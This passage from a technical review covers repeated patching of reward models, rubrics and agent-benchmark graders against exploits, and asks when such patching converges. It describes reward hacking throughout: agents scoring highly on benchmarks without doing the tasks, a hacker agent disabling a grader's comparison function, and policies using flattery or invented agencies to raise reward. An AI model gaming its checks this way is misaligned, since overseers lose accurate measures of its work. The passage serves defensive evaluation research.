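| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Scores mostly peaked early, but the policy kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Under the patent and credit card rules, the policy's later strategies used the original mechanism, with only the wording changed to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of a loophole but left its mechanism intact.

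The conclusion that the cycle does not settle down is true of the running total of loopholes, but that running total cannot fall. The scores are better evidence of whether any loopholes worth exploiting remained, and in most cases the scores had fallen well below their peak.

The reward in this experiment also kept the search going longer than a preference reward model might. It depended on a strategy's rank within its round, with an extra half point for beating the previous record, so the best of several nearly worthless loopholes still earned a substantial reward.

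The zeros in the last column are hard to interpret because the experiment did not separately check whether honest strategies could still pass. The patches may have closed every loophole that the policy tried in the last round, or they may have become so strict that honest strategies failed too. In a separate test, making the penalties for bad outcomes up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on the share of known loopholes that the policy eventually found.

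In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) patch written rubrics without expecting to eliminate exploits. A rubric is a weighted list of what an answer should contain or avoid, and a language model writes one for each training question. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that is as useless as possible but scores well. Another copy of the same model answers honestly without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not score at least 0.20 higher, the model revises the question and rubric, keeping only criteria on which the honest answer scores higher.

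Dai and colleagues adopt a revised rubric only if a new attack does worse against it than the previous attack did. After at most two rounds, they use the rubric for training even if the adversary still wins. They count a useless answer as a win even when it scores 0.19 below the honest one, so the number of wins exaggerates the remaining problem. On a benchmark of medical questions written by physicians, adding the adversary raised the trained policy's score by 2.7 points. Some of that gain may come from another step, in which they also use the exploits to revise the instructions for writing later questions and rubrics. But the result suggests that patching can improve the policy even if the reward can still be exploited.

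### Programs that check AI agents

Benchmarks for AI agents usually use a program to decide whether the agent completed a task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an AI system that searches a benchmark for a way to get a high score without doing the tasks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. A coding agent then patched each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack found.

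The patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Testing only the old exploits would have made nearly every patch look successful.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the benchmarks. The patches held up on benchmarks that kept the agent separate from the program grading it, used fixed scoring rules and accepted answers only in a defined format. On some of the others, the agent and the grader ran in the same environment, so the agent could often get around the patch. Those benchmarks need a redesign.

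The researchers ran three rounds of patching on the four more secure benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. However, the researchers chose these four partly because the first patch had worked well. The paper's table lists poor isolation as a major flaw in one of them, SWE-bench Pro, so good design does not fully explain which benchmarks improved. The zero results mean only that BenchJack found no further exploits, since no other attacker tried.

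### Adding a check for honest solutions

A patch can also block exploits by rejecting nearly everything. To prevent this, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use three language model agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A *hacker* tries to pass the check without doing the task, a *fixer* patches the checking program, and a *solver* tries to pass honestly. The patch takes effect only if the solver succeeds. Fixers working on different tasks can share their patches. The hacker can read the checking program's code, which agents usually can't do in ordinary evaluation.

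On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop ran for 14 rounds with the model Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out and devise new attacks. Before any patching, 62 percent of the known exploits and 76 percent of the attacks Gemini 3.1 Pro devised succeeded, but none succeeded from the eighth round onward. The table compares four versions of the loop.

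| Version of the loop | Round in which the hacker gave up | Known exploits that still worked | Stronger model's own attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the code, no sharing | 2 | 52% | 20% |
| Cannot read the code, shared patches | 5 | 6% | 0% |
| Reads the code, no sharing | 8 | 2% | 0% |
| Reads the code, shared patches | Had not after 14 | 0% | 0% |

The first version of the patching process finished after two rounds with most known exploits still working. Its patches made no difference against attacks by another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7. The last version was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, although none of the outside attacks worked. If the hacker stops finding exploits after a few rounds, it may just be too weak to find more.

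The zeros for KernelBench cover only attackers that couldn't adapt to the patches, because Zhong and colleagues generated the test attacks once and ran the same ones against every version of the checking program. The version the loop produced in its final round also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. It didn't use a standard method that most honest solutions relied on, so when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, nothing in the loop detected the mistake. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of the defenses, the program accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and still blocked every test attack.

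Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a varied collection of command-line tasks. Over 77 tasks and up to ten rounds per task, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50 to 39 percent. The stronger model's own attacks fell from 39 to 17 percent, while the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76 to 65 percent. All the KernelBench tasks share one checking program, so a patch found on one task protects the others. Every patch in the final program for the first KernelBench task came from work on other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks share much less. A few tasks can't be fixed by changing the checker, because honest and dishonest results look identical from where it runs.

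### Isolation first, then fifteen rounds

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October 2026 follow-up from an overlapping team, first moves the checking program into a separate environment that receives only the agent's expected output files. Patching rounds follow, and each patched checker must accept a collection of earlier honest solutions as well as a new one. A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the patching on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, took the tasks.

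| State | Its own attacks | Known exploits | Attacks with access to the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Isolated, no patches | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

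Isolation provided most of the protection against known exploits. After the researchers ran the patching rounds without it, 82.0 percent of those exploits still succeeded. Isolation barely affected an attacker who could read the code, but patching lowered that attacker's success rate by another third.

About two-thirds of the improvement against Opus 5's own attacks came in the first two rounds, and the last ten rounds lowered their success rate by only one percentage point. A team measuring only those attacks could reasonably have stopped after five rounds. But over those last ten rounds, the success rate of attacks made with access to the code fell by about ten percentage points, so the patches were still fixing real weaknesses.

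The follow-up also tested whether repeated rounds are necessary. In one comparison, the team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated task and made a single repair based on all of them. With the same kind of checks for honest solutions, attackers with access to the code succeeded 83.3 percent of the time after the single repair, compared with 63.1 percent after repeated rounds. Without those checks, the attackers' success rate fell to 72.5 percent, but only 83.0 percent of honest attempts passed.

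One task shows why repeated rounds helped. After the first repair, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the new tests relied on. The fixer replaced the function, and the next attack targeted the replacement. Attacks collected before the first repair could not have revealed a weakness in the repair itself. On this task, Opus 5 with access to the code succeeded in all three attempts against the version repaired once and in none against the final version.

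The follow-up's KernelBench results make the earlier zeros look less conclusive. After patching, hardly any known exploits or unaided attacks succeeded, again, but the three test models succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts when they could read the checking code. Isolation alone had already reduced the success rate of their unaided attacks to about 3 percent or less, which left little room for later patching rounds to lower it.

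### What separates the cases that settled

The table summarizes the main experiments. "Old attacks" are those the designers patched against or knew from other sources, and "new attacks" come from further search or training.

| Experiment | Rounds | How each patch worked | Old attacks at the end | New attacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Tseng and colleagues | 9 | Training on games against the attacker | Rarely win | Win 81% of games at 512 search steps |
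| Language task, Wallace and colleagues | 20 | Training on workers' sentences | Not reported | Fool the model less often than at first |
| Reward model, Wolf and colleagues | 4 | Training on newly labeled responses | Not tested separately | Overoptimization milder but still present |
| Regulations, Liu and colleagues | 100 | Adding written rules | Blocked as worded | Continue, mostly with lower scores |
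| Four agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues | 3 | Editing code | Near zero after one patch | Below 10%, and zero on two benchmarks |
| KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues | 14 | Editing one shared checking program | 0% | 0%, without adapting to the patches |
| Terminal Bench, Zhong and colleagues | Up to 10 | Editing each task's checking program | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* | 15 | Editing code after isolation | 5% | 12%, or 63% with access to the code |

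Patching worked best when one change blocked a route that many exploits shared, such as access to the grader or a weakness in a common checking program. It worked worst when each patch covered one version of an exploit and the attacker could easily produce another. This happened in both the Go and regulation experiments, although the first patched a neural network and the second patched text. The number of rounds explains little of the difference in results. Three were enough for BenchJack to run out of exploits on two benchmarks, while 100 did not stop the search for loopholes in regulations.

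Some of the apparent success also reflects weaker tests. The zeros for KernelBench were measured with attacks prepared in advance, and those for WebArena and OSWorld with the same auditor that had guided the patches. Go looks worse partly because researchers trained a new attacker specifically to beat the final version of KataGo, which would have counted as a success if it had been tested only against the old attacks.

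These results apply only partly to learned reward models. Isolation, the most effective single step against known exploits in the follow-up, works because a cheating agent usually has to interfere with something outside its answer. It can't protect a preference reward model in the same way, because the exploit is in the answer the model has to score. The nearest equivalent is to remove a feature before scoring, for example by converting every response to plain text so that bullet points can't raise the score. That would not work for flattery or false confidence, which designers can't remove without rewriting the response.

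The effects of a patch are also harder to predict for a reward model than for a checking program. Editing a checking program changes particular lines of code, and the team can rerun old honest solutions to see what broke. Retraining a reward model has wider effects and may undo earlier corrections. KataGo is the closer comparison because its developers also patched a neural network by training it on examples, and the network failed to generalize from one ring of stones to the next.

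In other respects, a learned reward model should be easier to patch adequately. A checking program usually gives full credit to any exploit that passes, so a single remaining exploit can still earn full reward after developers have removed a hundred others. A reward model gives graded scores, and retraining can shrink an exploit's bonus until the KL penalty outweighs it. Wolf and colleagues saw overoptimization become milder without disappearing, as this would predict. But theirs is the only experiment in the table that trained policies against a learned reward model over several rounds. It used small models and a simulated judge, and it did not track which exploits survived.

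## Conditions for convergence and rules for stopping

Wolf and colleagues patched a reward model over four rounds. Policies could still overoptimize it afterward, but less severely. Whether that counts as convergence depends on what people expect patching to achieve.

### Three meanings of convergence

In the strictest sense, patching has converged when the reward model has no exploits left. Nobody can establish this by testing, because there are too many possible responses to check. Nearly every learned reward model is also hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

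A weaker claim is that a particular attacker no longer finds exploits. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports this result after two rounds of Adv-RM. This claim is easy to test, but it holds only for that attacker and the amount of searching it did.

A team about to train a policy mainly needs to know whether any remaining exploit will make the gold reward fall before the planned run ends. Exploits that don't are acceptable, even if an attacker can find them. The team can test this by training a policy to the planned KL divergence and measuring the gold reward along the way. It has to repeat the test if it later chooses a longer run or a weaker KL penalty.

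A reward model without exploits would pass both of these tests, but passing one doesn't imply passing the other. An attacker may find gibberish that no policy under a KL penalty would write, so a successful attack doesn't show that an ordinary run will go wrong. An ordinary run may also be unsafe even if the attack fails, because Adv-RM's formula steers the attacker away from exploits that both of its reward models score highly.

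### What each meaning requires

Patching can eliminate every exploit only if there are finitely many kinds of exploit, each patch fixes a whole kind rather than one wording of it, and retraining introduces no new errors.

There are finitely many texts of a fixed length, and so finitely many exploits, but the number of kinds of exploit matters more. If there are ten kinds with 1,000 wordings each, and a team makes one patch per round, it needs ten rounds if each patch closes a whole kind and 10,000 if each patch closes a single wording.

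New errors can stop progress even when every patch works. If each round removes a fraction *f* of the current exploits and retraining opens *b* new ones, the number of exploits *n* changes according to

$$n_{t+1}=(1-f)\,n_t+b$$

and levels off at *b*/*f*. Starting from 100 exploits, a team that removes half in each round and opens five new ones will count about 100, 55, 33 and 21. That looks like steady progress toward zero, but the number will never fall below ten.

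The other two meanings are less demanding. A particular attacker fails once the patches cover every exploit it can find, which may take only one round if its search is narrow. The condition that no exploit is worth using can hold even if new errors keep appearing in every round, provided they are too small or too rare for the planned training to amplify. The ten leftover exploits could all be harmless, or one of them could come to dominate the policy's behavior, so a team can't use the count alone to decide whether to continue.

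### The double-oracle argument

Game theory gives one reason to expect repeated patching to end. The *double-oracle algorithm*, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, solves games between two opponents who have too many strategies to list. Here the opponents would be an attacker who chooses exploits and a designer who chooses reward models.

Each player starts with a list of one strategy. In every round, the algorithm finds the best mixture of strategies for each player, using only the strategies on the two lists. It then searches all of each player's possible strategies for the best reply to the opponent's mixture and adds that reply to the player's list. When neither player can improve on their current mixture, the two mixtures form an equilibrium of the full game, and the algorithm stops.

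Zhang and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm has to stop if both players have finitely many strategies. Every round before the last adds at least one new strategy to a player's list, and eventually none are left to add. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) proves a similar result for games with more players.

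An algorithm that eventually stops may still go through most of the strategies first. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. The player with the higher number scores one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick *n* − 1. But if the highest number on either list is 7, the best reply is never above 8, because 8 earns the extra point against 7 and larger numbers don't. The highest number on the lists therefore rises by at most one per round.

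A player can choose its number one binary digit at a time, so 20 yes-or-no choices can specify about a million strategies. If both players start in the lower half of the range, which happens a quarter of the time when starts are random, the algorithm needs more than half a million rounds. Patching would follow the same pattern if a policy answered each patch with slightly stronger flattery, and each patch covered flattery only up to the strength designers had just seen.

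In another of their games, the results are more encouraging. One player picks a string of 20 binary digits, and the other tries to guess it. Reaching an exact equilibrium takes on the order of a million rounds, but after 200 rounds neither player can gain more than about 0.02 points by changing strategy, when a win scores 1 and a loss −1. A team that requires only that no exploit be worthwhile is hoping for a game like this one, where the remaining gains become negligible long before play reaches an exact equilibrium.

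Zhang and Sandholm report that the algorithm usually converges fast in practice, in tens or hundreds of rounds even for enormous games. Researchers have run far fewer rounds with preference reward models, between one and four.

A retrained reward model also fits the algorithm's assumptions poorly. The algorithm requires the best possible reply in each round, but retraining may leave some listed exploits in place. Reinforcement learning may also miss the best attack, and the process then ends only because the attacker was weak. The algorithm plays a mixture of the strategies on the designer's list, while teams usually keep only the latest reward model and discard earlier ones, some of which may resist attacks that fool the new one. A network's weights have a finite number of possible settings on a digital computer, but each setting is a separate strategy with its own errors, so the guarantee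 gives no useful bound on how long patching will take.

Even a true equilibrium could leave exploits that raise the reward, because equilibrium means only that neither side can do better with the strategies available to it. If the designer cannot train a reward model that distinguishes tact from flattery, the process may converge with flattery still earning extra reward.

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that with infinitely many strategies and continuous payoffs, the double oracle algorithm still reaches an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds. The remaining gap doesn't have to shrink in every round, even in some finite games, so one bad round is weak evidence that patching has stopped working.

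### A dispute about the number of corrections

Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that RLHF is at high risk from exploits because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. People can correct the reward model during training, but the policy may find exploits faster than people can fix them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, disagreed in the comments, arguing that when a policy exploits the reward model, the exploit appears in the responses people label next, and their labels correct it. The reward model only has to be accurate enough about what the current policy writes, and each batch of labels allows a little more training. Greenblatt didn't claim that the resulting reward model would work on every input. On this view, a reward model that is easy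 to exploit just needs more labels. Greenblatt expected that need to shrink, because larger models seemed to learn more from each label and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve the process.

Gleave accepted much of this, including that enough rounds would probably give an accurate reward model, but still questioned how many corrections that would take. If the reward model generalizes well from each correction, the number might grow in proportion to the task's complexity. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, it might grow exponentially, and then developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

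Suppose there are 20 stylistic features, each either present or absent. Correcting them separately, at 500 training pairs per feature, takes 10,000 pairs. If every combination needs its own 500 pairs, the total is over 500 million.

Gleave acknowledged that such arguments are hard to settle without numbers, which neither side had. Some have appeared since. Aouad and colleagues' proof for a simplified model implies that the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. This supports Gleave, although labels on the current policy's responses may be more useful than the comparisons in that proof, which is Greenblatt's point. Wolf and colleagues' results over four rounds are closer to Greenblatt's view, since labeling each new policy's output made overoptimization milder, but the gains were small after the third round.

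The evidence only partly supports Greenblatt's expectation about larger models. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that robustness clearly improved with size among models trained on attacks, but improved little among models fine-tuned only on ordinary data. Size seems to make corrections more effective without replacing them. The attacks were simple, such as adding a few tokens to the end of a spam email. Anthropic has also said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, which suggests that the trend Greenblatt described has not simply continued.

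Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about what happens between corrections. Greenblatt thought a policy that exploits its reward model is mostly just less useful. Gleave agreed that the worst case in ordinary RLHF is probably a policy that moves from one exploit to the next, which is useless but not very dangerous. But Gleave also worried that rewarding bad behavior for a while might build up something in the policy that later training would conceal rather than remove. To avoid this, Gleave suggested training a policy on the current reward model, having people label its responses, and then returning the policy to its last saved version before continuing with the corrected reward model. Wolf and colleagues' results give this some support, since restarting the policy worked better than continuing from a bad one. The amount of extra training needed would also measure how much work a fragile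 reward model adds.

Greenblatt's argument seems right for tasks where people can recognize a bad response and label often enough to keep up. It doesn't apply to responses that people can't judge, and both of them accepted that the process depends on people not being fooled.

A team can find out which side is right about its own reward model by recording how many new labels it takes to move the peak of the gold reward one nat further. If the number stays roughly constant, patching is practical. If it doubles with every nat, the tenth additional nat will need over 500 times as many labels as the first.

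### Estimating what remains

A team can't count the exploits it hasn't found, but it can estimate how likely the next one is to be new. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a sample contains *N* sightings and $n_1$ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

$$\Pr(\text{next sighting is a new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Imagine that a team collects 50 confirmed exploits, each from a different prompt, and sorts them by kind.

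| Kind of exploit | Sightings |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 18 |
| Padding | 14 |
| False citations | 9 |
| Curt sign-offs | 4 |
| Invented agencies | 2 |
| Three other kinds | 1 each |

Three of the eight kinds appear only once in the 50 sightings, so the estimated chance that the next exploit is a new kind is 3/50, or 6 percent. The denominator is the number of sightings, not the number of kinds, because the estimate is the share of sightings whose kind would be new if the team had seen only the other 49. If the team reads another 25 exploits, it should expect at most about 1.5 new kinds.

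The estimate assumes that sightings are independent and come from an unchanging source. A thousand replies from one trained policy may all show the same habit, so several short runs with different random seeds make a better sample than one long run. The team also has to start a new count after each patch, because the retrained reward model has a different set of exploits. The result also depends on how broadly people define a kind of exploit. If the three exploits seen only once are counted as unusual forms of flattery, the estimate drops to zero.

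A zero estimate from a small sample proves little. A better check is to freeze the list and then collect fresh exploits. If none of 300 belongs to a new kind, the team can be 95 percent confident that new kinds make up less than 1 percent of what this source produces.

The formula also ignores how much each exploit adds to the score, so exploits with low probability can still be important. Suppose exploits make up 1 percent of the starting policy's responses, and 6 percent of those exploits are of unseen kinds. If each unseen exploit adds 8β to the score and the team has patched all the others, unseen exploits make up about 64 percent of the optimal policy's output. This is another reason to sample from trained policies.

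### How fast one method kept finding exploits

Baldo and colleagues published the step at which each penalty first took effect under Dynalize, their method of adding penalties during training. The table counts these first appearances, and its merged columns treat overlapping descriptions as one habit. In counseling, they combine five penalties for unrequested explanations, and two penalties each for restating the client's words, hedging and reassurance. In writing, they combine three penalties for excessive length or overlong endings.

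| Training steps | Counseling | Counseling, merged | Writing | Writing, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

In the published results, discovery of new habits slowed in writing but not in counseling. With descriptions of the same habit merged, it slowed in both, and if anything more in counseling. Neither run had stopped producing new habits by step 200. These curves can't show where discovery would have ended, because there were so few discoveries and the trend depends heavily on which descriptions count as the same.

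The collection method also affects the curves. Dynalize adds at most one penalty every five steps, so no row could exceed about ten. If the language model that proposes penalties identified several habits early, some would have been added later, making later discovery look faster than it was. The policy was also changing in response to the penalties, so a late entry may be a habit that did not exist earlier. A team can tell these cases apart by searching its saved early replies for the habits it discovered late.

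The counts give every habit equal weight, though some were more common than others. The most common counseling habits, such as stacked questions and casual filler, were all on the list by step 47. Five of the six penalties added after step 150 targeted less frequent habits that disappeared within a few steps. The later discoveries therefore seem to have mattered less, even though the published counseling curve shows no lasting decline. The counts also leave out habits that returned. For writing tasks, Dynalize dropped its penalty for excessive length and had to restore it at step 45.

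These records don't allow a Good-Turing estimate, because the formula depends on how often each habit turned up and Dynalize discards proposals that repeat an active penalty. A team using such a method should save the discarded proposals.

### Which attacker to hold back

A team needs at least one attacker whose exploits are never added to the training pairs. It should use a different search method from the attackers used for patching, since Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack could leave another almost as successful as before. If the team finds exploits in ordinary training runs, it can hold back an adversarial policy like the one in Adv-RM, preferably with a second reward model trained on different comparisons. If it uses Adv-RM, it can hold back word swaps suggested by a language model and an ordinary run that continues well past the planned length.

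The team should train or run the held-back attacker against the final reward model instead of reusing saved attacks, and record how long the attacker searched.

If the attacker succeeds, the team still has to ask whether ordinary training would make the exploit common. An exploit that occurs in one in a million of the starting policy's responses needs a reward bonus of nearly 14β to appear in half of the optimal policy's responses. With a bonus of 5β, the same exploit would stay below 0.02 percent, and patching it could do more harm than good. The frequency of a single text is a poor estimate of the exploit's frequency, because thousands of texts may show the same exploit.

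A held-back attacker becomes less useful as a test with repeated use. Once the exploits it finds become training pairs, the team needs another attacker for the next final test. Even if the team never trains on those exploits, repeatedly using the attacker's results to choose among reward models favors those that happen to resist it. Gleave's post makes a similar point about evaluation tools in general. A tool that helps decide when to abort a run comes under some optimization pressure, much as researchers can overfit to a test set.

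### When another round is worthwhile

The following procedure puts the pieces together.

1. Before the first round, choose the planned KL divergence, the gold reward and the smallest fall in gold reward that would matter. Set aside the final attacker and a set of prompts.
2. After each patch, check whether the listed exploits still earn a bonus. If they do, fix the training pairs before searching for anything new.
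3. Train a fresh policy from the original starting model to the planned KL divergence. If the gold reward holds up, run the final attacker and check whether anything it finds would pay.
4. If the gold reward falls too far, or the final attacker finds an exploit that would pay, sort the exploits by kind and compare the result with the previous round before deciding whether to patch again.

Another round is justified if the last patch removed the exploit it targeted, the new policy uses a different one, and the gold reward improved by more than it varies between identical runs. Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment would have stopped at the second step, because they did not report whether the new reward model still rewarded the 20 listed habits.

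Suppose a team plans to train to 30 nats. At first the gold reward peaks at 12 nats. One round of patching moves the peak to 18, and a second moves it to 20. If each round keeps adding a third as much as the one before, all future rounds together will add about one nat, leaving the peak near 21, and the team should look for another remedy. Two gains are weak evidence of a trend, so the team should repeat each run with a few random seeds before deciding. The decision would be different if the first round had added two nats and the second six.

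A round of Adv-RM takes about as much computation as training an ordinary reward model and policy together, so the team should compare the expected gain with what the same computation or money could achieve elsewhere.

### What to do instead of another round

| What the team observes | Remedy to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the improvement comes before the gold reward peaks | Shorter training | Requires measuring the gold reward during the run |
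| Many weak exploits of different kinds | Tighter KL limit | Also holds back real improvements |
| Every automated judge likes an exploit that people can recognize | Fresh human labels | Slow and expensive |
| Habits are easy to describe and keep changing during the run | Penalties during training | A judge has to read every response |
| The same kind of exploit keeps returning in new forms | Redesigned evaluator | Earlier test results no longer apply |

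Shorter training takes the fewest resources of any remedy and should usually be tried first. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have recovered nearly three-quarters of Dynalize's final advantage in both counseling and writing. With two other judges, the share for counseling was 60 and 77 percent. These figures are slightly too high because the checkpoint that scores best on a benchmark does so partly by luck.

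A tighter KL limit often has much the same effect as stopping early, as Gao and colleagues found. A team can set the limit once and reuse it for similar runs, without paying people to evaluate every checkpoint. But it is a poor choice when one strong exploit causes most of the trouble, because it holds back every real improvement to suppress an exploit that a patch might remove.

Fresh human labels are the best remedy for errors that come from the original preference data or are shared by all the automated judges. The labels should cover the current policy's outputs, as Greenblatt's argument requires. If annotators also prefer the exploit, more labels will strengthen it, so the team needs experts, clearer instructions or a different kind of check.

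Penalties during training suit a team that can't retrain its reward model, perhaps because another company owns it. Penalties can respond within a few steps, while a new reward model requires restarting the policy's training. But they don't fix the reward model's flaws, so the next policy trained on it needs the penalties too. Dynalize also didn't eliminate the most common habits, which persisted at low rates until the end of training.

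Redesigning the evaluator makes sense when patches block particular wordings but the same kind of exploit keeps returning. One example is the reply that attributes its egg-boiling time to a nonexistent agency. Corrupted pairs can teach a reward model what invented agencies tend to look like, but a policy can then invent more convincing ones. An evaluator that looks up the agency before scoring the reply prevents this, however the policy words the claim. Gleave's post describes something similar in cryptography, where people broke ciphers for decades until designers produced ones that have withstood serious attack since. Preference reward models may never have an equivalent for flattery or tone, since there is nothing to look up. But when a program or a search can check a claim, a team that has patched the same exploit twice should probably build that check.
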